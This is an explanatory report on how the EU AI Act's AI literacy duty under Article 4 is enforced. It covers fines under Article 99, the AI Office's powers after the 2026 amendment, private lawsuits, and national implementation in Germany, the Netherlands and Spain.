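Hypothetical examples would also help small firms judge how much they need to do. The repository is weak here because large companies tend to describe programmes well above the legal minimum. A small firm would learn more from an account of a bakery that meets the duty with an hour's instruction and a page of rules than from another account of a corporate academy.

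It is unclear how far the Commission and the AI Board have got with the practical examples and the Board's recommendations. On 28 July 2026, AI Campus described both as tasks ahead. A month later, Interface was still urging policymakers to develop practical examples. In late November, the first page of the Commission's repository listed ten practices, including those of Generali and Asimov AI, none labelled as an example under Article 4(2). The examples may appear elsewhere, most likely on the AI Act Service Desk's website. Organisations cannot wait for the examples or the recommendations, because their own duty under Article 4(1) does not depend on them.

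## Who enforces the duty and what a breach can cost

The AI Office writes the guidance on Article 4, but national authorities decide whether most organisations have complied. According to the 2025 text of the Q&A, supervision and sanctions are the job of the market surveillance authorities, which check compliance with the AI Act in each member state. A German supermarket, for example, answers to a German authority. The AI Office supports these authorities by working with the AI Board to make their practice consistent.

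### The start of enforcement

For the duty's first eighteen months, no authority supervised compliance. The AI Office gave two dates for the start of enforcement, 3 August 2026 in one answer and 2 August in the next. Inside Privacy and Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* both repeated 3 August. The correct date is 2 August, the Act's general date of application, as Recital 40 of the amending regulation confirms. The discrepancy makes little practical difference because 2 August fell on a Sunday.

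The new wording of Article 4, which lightened the duty, took effect on 27 July, six days before the authorities began supervising it. They therefore never supervised the stricter duty that companies had prepared for.

The Q&A includes the question of whether an authority can still punish a company for having done nothing to meet the duty in 2025, but the AI Office did not really answer it. It replied that the Act's prohibitions had applied since 2 February 2025 and that cooperation between authorities would ensure a coherent application of the rules.

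A company that still has no measures gains little from this uncertainty, because it is in breach today. It matters more to a company that let its recruiters use a screening tool throughout 2025 and trained them only in September 2026. If its country had no penalty rule for Article 4 at the time, the company could object that a later rule cannot apply retroactively. An authority with limited staff would probably prefer a case about current conduct.

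### The fines in Article 99

Article 99 of the Act sets three tiers of fines. None of them mentions Article 4, either before or after the 2026 amendment. *Chapter XII Penalties*, a page on the independent website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, shows both versions of the article.

| Maximum fine | What it punishes | Relevance to AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| €35 million or 7% of turnover | Prohibited AI practices (Article 5) | None |
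| €15 million or 3% of turnover | Listed duties, including those of deployers of high-risk systems (Article 26) and transparency duties (Article 50) | Article 4 is not on the list |
| €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request | Applies if an organisation misleads an authority about its training |

The percentages refer to worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. If the advertising agency with 40 employees had a turnover of €5 million and sent an authority an invented list of training sessions, it could be fined at most €50,000, not €7.5 million.

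The €15 million figure nevertheless often appears in articles about AI literacy. The website SAIG, for example, places Article 4 in the middle tier as one of the "deployer obligations". But the only deployer obligations in that tier are those in Article 26 and the transparency duties in Article 50. An organisation that neglects both Article 4 and Article 26 could receive a fine of that size once Article 26 applies, but the fine would be for breaching Article 26.

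In a post on an EU law blog before the amendment, Cabral (2025) concluded that the AI Act alone did not allow fines for breaches of Article 4. He noted that authorities had other powers, but found it strange to create an obligation without a corresponding fine. The AI Office wrote in its Q&A that authorities "could impose penalties" under the national laws that member states had to adopt by 2 August 2025, and did not claim that Article 99 set a fine. These positions are compatible because national law can provide for a fine that the AI Act does not.

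The Digital Omnibus has made that route clearer by amending Article 99(1), which now requires member states to lay down penalties and other enforcement measures for "any infringement" of the Act rather than for "infringements". It also adds administrative fines to the measures they may choose, alongside warnings and non-monetary measures. A government must therefore provide some response to a breach of Article 4, but that response does not have to be a fine.

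The Act sets no maximum for a national fine under Article 4, but it requires penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. A government that set a maximum above €15 million would struggle to justify punishing missing training more heavily than the misuse of a high-risk system. Member states also decide how far authorities may fine public bodies, so a town hall and a private employer with the same failings may face different consequences.

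### How authorities should weigh a breach

According to the Q&A, any sanction must be proportionate and fit the individual case. The AI Office said the relevant factors include the nature and gravity of the infringement and whether the organisation acted intentionally or negligently. It added that a sanction might be more likely if there is proof that a lack of training or guidance caused an incident.

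Article 99(7) gives a longer list of factors for administrative fines. Authorities should consider how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. They should also consider the organisation's size, its cooperation, whether it reported the breach itself and what it did to limit the harm.

These factors could lead to very different results for two organisations that have both done nothing. A baker who lets an assistant write the weekly newsletter with a chatbot has probably harmed nobody, and a warning should be enough. A supermarket chain would be in a worse position if its untrained recruiters had rejected hundreds of older applicants because of a tool's scores. If the recruiters had asked for training and the chain had refused, its conduct would also look deliberate.

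SAIG expects authorities to treat poor AI literacy as an aggravating factor in a larger case more often than as a ground for a separate fine. This prediction is more convincing than SAIG's claim about the €15 million tier, because Article 99(7) requires authorities to consider an organisation's technical and organisational measures. An authority investigating discrimination by a recruitment tool would naturally ask who had trained the recruiters. It would have less reason to inspect a company where nothing had gone wrong.

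### The AI Office's new powers

The Q&A's description of who enforces the duty no longer applies to every company. Under Article 75(1), as amended in 2026, the AI Office alone enforces "the obligations under this Regulation" for certain AI systems. These include systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category has exceptions in areas such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement and regulated products.

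This power covers the providers of those systems, and deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. OpenAI would therefore answer to the AI Office as the provider of ChatGPT, while an advertising agency whose writers use ChatGPT would still answer to its national authority.

The amending regulation does not state whether the obligations in question include Article 4. Recital 31 suggests that they do not, since it describes the AI Office's task as supervising the compliance of AI systems, whereas Article 4 concerns people. The 2025 Q&A and the European Commission's skills page both assign Article 4 to national authorities without exception, but both predate the amendment. The wording of Article 75(1) favours including Article 4, because Article 4 is an obligation under the regulation and concerns staff who deal with the provider's systems.

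If the broader reading is right, the €15 million tier does apply to a small group of companies. Article 75c allows the AI Office to impose fines at that level for infringing "any applicable provision", including those that Article 99(4) does not list. A large model developer could therefore be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for neglecting its staff's AI literacy. A case would more probably concern sales staff or contractors than engineers, who are likely to understand the developer's models.

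The AI Office would have to send the company its preliminary findings before deciding. It could order the company to comply within a reasonable period, or close the case by making the company's commitments binding. If the company ignored the decision, the AI Office could impose periodic payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office's powers expire five years after the infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, five years after it ends.

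A national authority that suspects one of these companies can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act, and must give reasons if it will not.

### Lawsuits by people who suffer harm

Someone harmed by an organisation's lack of AI literacy may also sue. The AI Office calls this private enforcement in the Q&A, as opposed to public enforcement by authorities. Ropes & Gray pointed out that such lawsuits were possible even before August 2026.

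Any right to compensation has to come from national law. Asked whether employees could sue an employer for inadequate training, the AI Office replied that the provider of an AI system can be sued under national law when there is damage. It added that the AI Act creates neither criminal offences nor a right to compensation. The reply only partly addresses the question, because it mentions providers and most employers are deployers. But the Act creates no right to compensation against either, so an employee who has merely missed a course cannot base a claim for damages on it.

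A rejected job applicant has a more realistic case, for example under discrimination law. The applicant could use Article 4 to help show that the employer was careless. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. If the claim depends on carelessness, the applicant would usually have to show that it caused the rejection. That would be difficult if a well-trained recruiter would have rejected the application too.

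Under the new sentence in Article 4 about individuals, an applicant can no longer prove that an employer broke the article just by pointing to one recruiter's ignorance. The applicant needs evidence about the employer's AI literacy measures, and the employer holds that evidence. A complaint to the market surveillance authority costs less than a lawsuit and may uncover the evidence, but it does not lead to compensation.

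### Germany

Germany adopted its implementing law shortly before enforcement began. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat approved it on 10 July. The law appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 28 July and entered into force the next day, almost a year after the deadline for naming authorities.

Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority unless the law names another. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI systems directly connected with regulated financial activities at the companies it oversees. A bank could therefore answer to BaFin for training the staff who use its credit-scoring tool and to the Bundesnetzagentur for training those who write job advertisements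 with a chatbot. The federal states supervise their own public bodies and media companies' use of AI for journalism and advertising.

People can send complaints about any breach of the Act to a central office at the Bundesnetzagentur. If another authority is responsible, the office forwards the complaint and tells the complainant which authority will handle it. This helps employees or job applicants who could not be expected to know which cases fall to other authorities.

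The Bundesnetzagentur gives more detailed advice on records than the Commission does. It recommends that organisations document the training, set goals, assign responsibilities and regularly evaluate whether the measures have met those goals. It does not require organisations to submit their plans for regular advance checks.

The German law also provides for fines under Article 99(1). Its opening section refers to fines for breaches of the AI Act in general, but this does not mean that every breach carries one. A German company can check whether the law's list of offences includes Article 4 before relying on a figure from an advertisement for training.

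### The Netherlands and Spain

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has published two guides on AI literacy. Such guidance is not binding, but SAIG considers demonstrable compliance with it a strong sign that an organisation meets Article 4. An organisation that relies on the guides should therefore keep records that show how it followed them.

Under a draft of the Dutch government's *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the AP would share enforcement of Article 4 with the financial regulator AFM and the central bank. AFM's assessment of the draft, *Uitvoeringstoets verordening artificiële intelligentie*, says AFM would cover financial institutions whose business operations it already supervises.

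Under the draft, these authorities can order an organisation to end a breach of Article 4 and, if it does not, step in at its expense. Dutch administrative law generally allows an authority with this power to demand penalty payments instead. Penalty payments would suit Article 4 better, because it would be impractical for the AP to train an organisation's staff itself, such as a supermarket's recruiters.

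The draft contains no fine for breaching Article 4 as such. This looks deliberate, because the draft adds fines for several other duties missing from Article 99's list, such as reporting serious incidents and assessing the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. It also allows fines for giving an authority false information. A Dutch employer that admits it has trained nobody would therefore risk an order, but it could be fined immediately if it falsely claimed to have run a course. In either case, the authorities could charge it for the cost of supervision.

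The Dutch rules may still change. The draft predates the Digital Omnibus, and the Dutch law firm De Clercq describes a version with ten market surveillance authorities, more than the draft names. A public consultation ran from 20 April to 1 June 2026, according to the vendor Glacis (2026). Members of the Dutch parliament noted that the government had accepted a later start date for the Dutch act than EU law requires, and asked whether the Commission might open infringement proceedings.

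AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, follows the Commission's guidance, under which keeping records is optional. Its *Shared resources* page reproduces the Commission's advice on courses, support for small firms and competence frameworks. The page still lists a new version of the DigComp framework as due in 2025, so it may be out of date, and a Spanish company should check AESIA's answers against the current Article 4. The page does not cover sanctions. Any Spanish fine for breaching Article 4 would need a basis in Spanish law, just as a fine in another member state would need a basis in that state's law.

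### Is a training log enough?

Since Article 4 was reworded, an employer might argue with some force that a training log is full proof of compliance, because the article no longer sets a level of literacy that a log might fail to show. If that is right, the employer would need only to book a generic webinar and file the list of participants.

But Article 4 still requires employers to take account of what their staff know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. A training log with a date, a course title and 40 names is not evidence that an employer did this, and may even be evidence that it did not. If the log lists the advertising agency's two personnel officers with its writers for the same hour on writing better prompts, it seems that nobody considered how the system would affect job applicants.

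The Bundesnetzagentur leaves organisations free to choose their measures, but says their decisions should be "plausible and understandable". It advises them to start by identifying who works with which systems, for what purpose and with what risks. An official who follows this advice would ask why an organisation chose a particular course for particular people, and an attendance list doesn't contain that information.

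This is one regulator's advice, however, and Article 4 does not require employers to put their reasons in writing. Sometimes a good log makes the reasons obvious, as when it records that the agency's writers spent 90 minutes finding invented facts in chatbot drafts. For the screening tool, the agency should still keep its note on why the personnel officers need more depth.

An employer has the strongest case for relying on its records when a suitable training course fails. It may choose the course carefully and record its reasons, yet still have recruiters who trust every score the AI system gives. The employer could probably prove that it had complied with Article 4, but the recruiters' mistakes could still lead to a discrimination claim.
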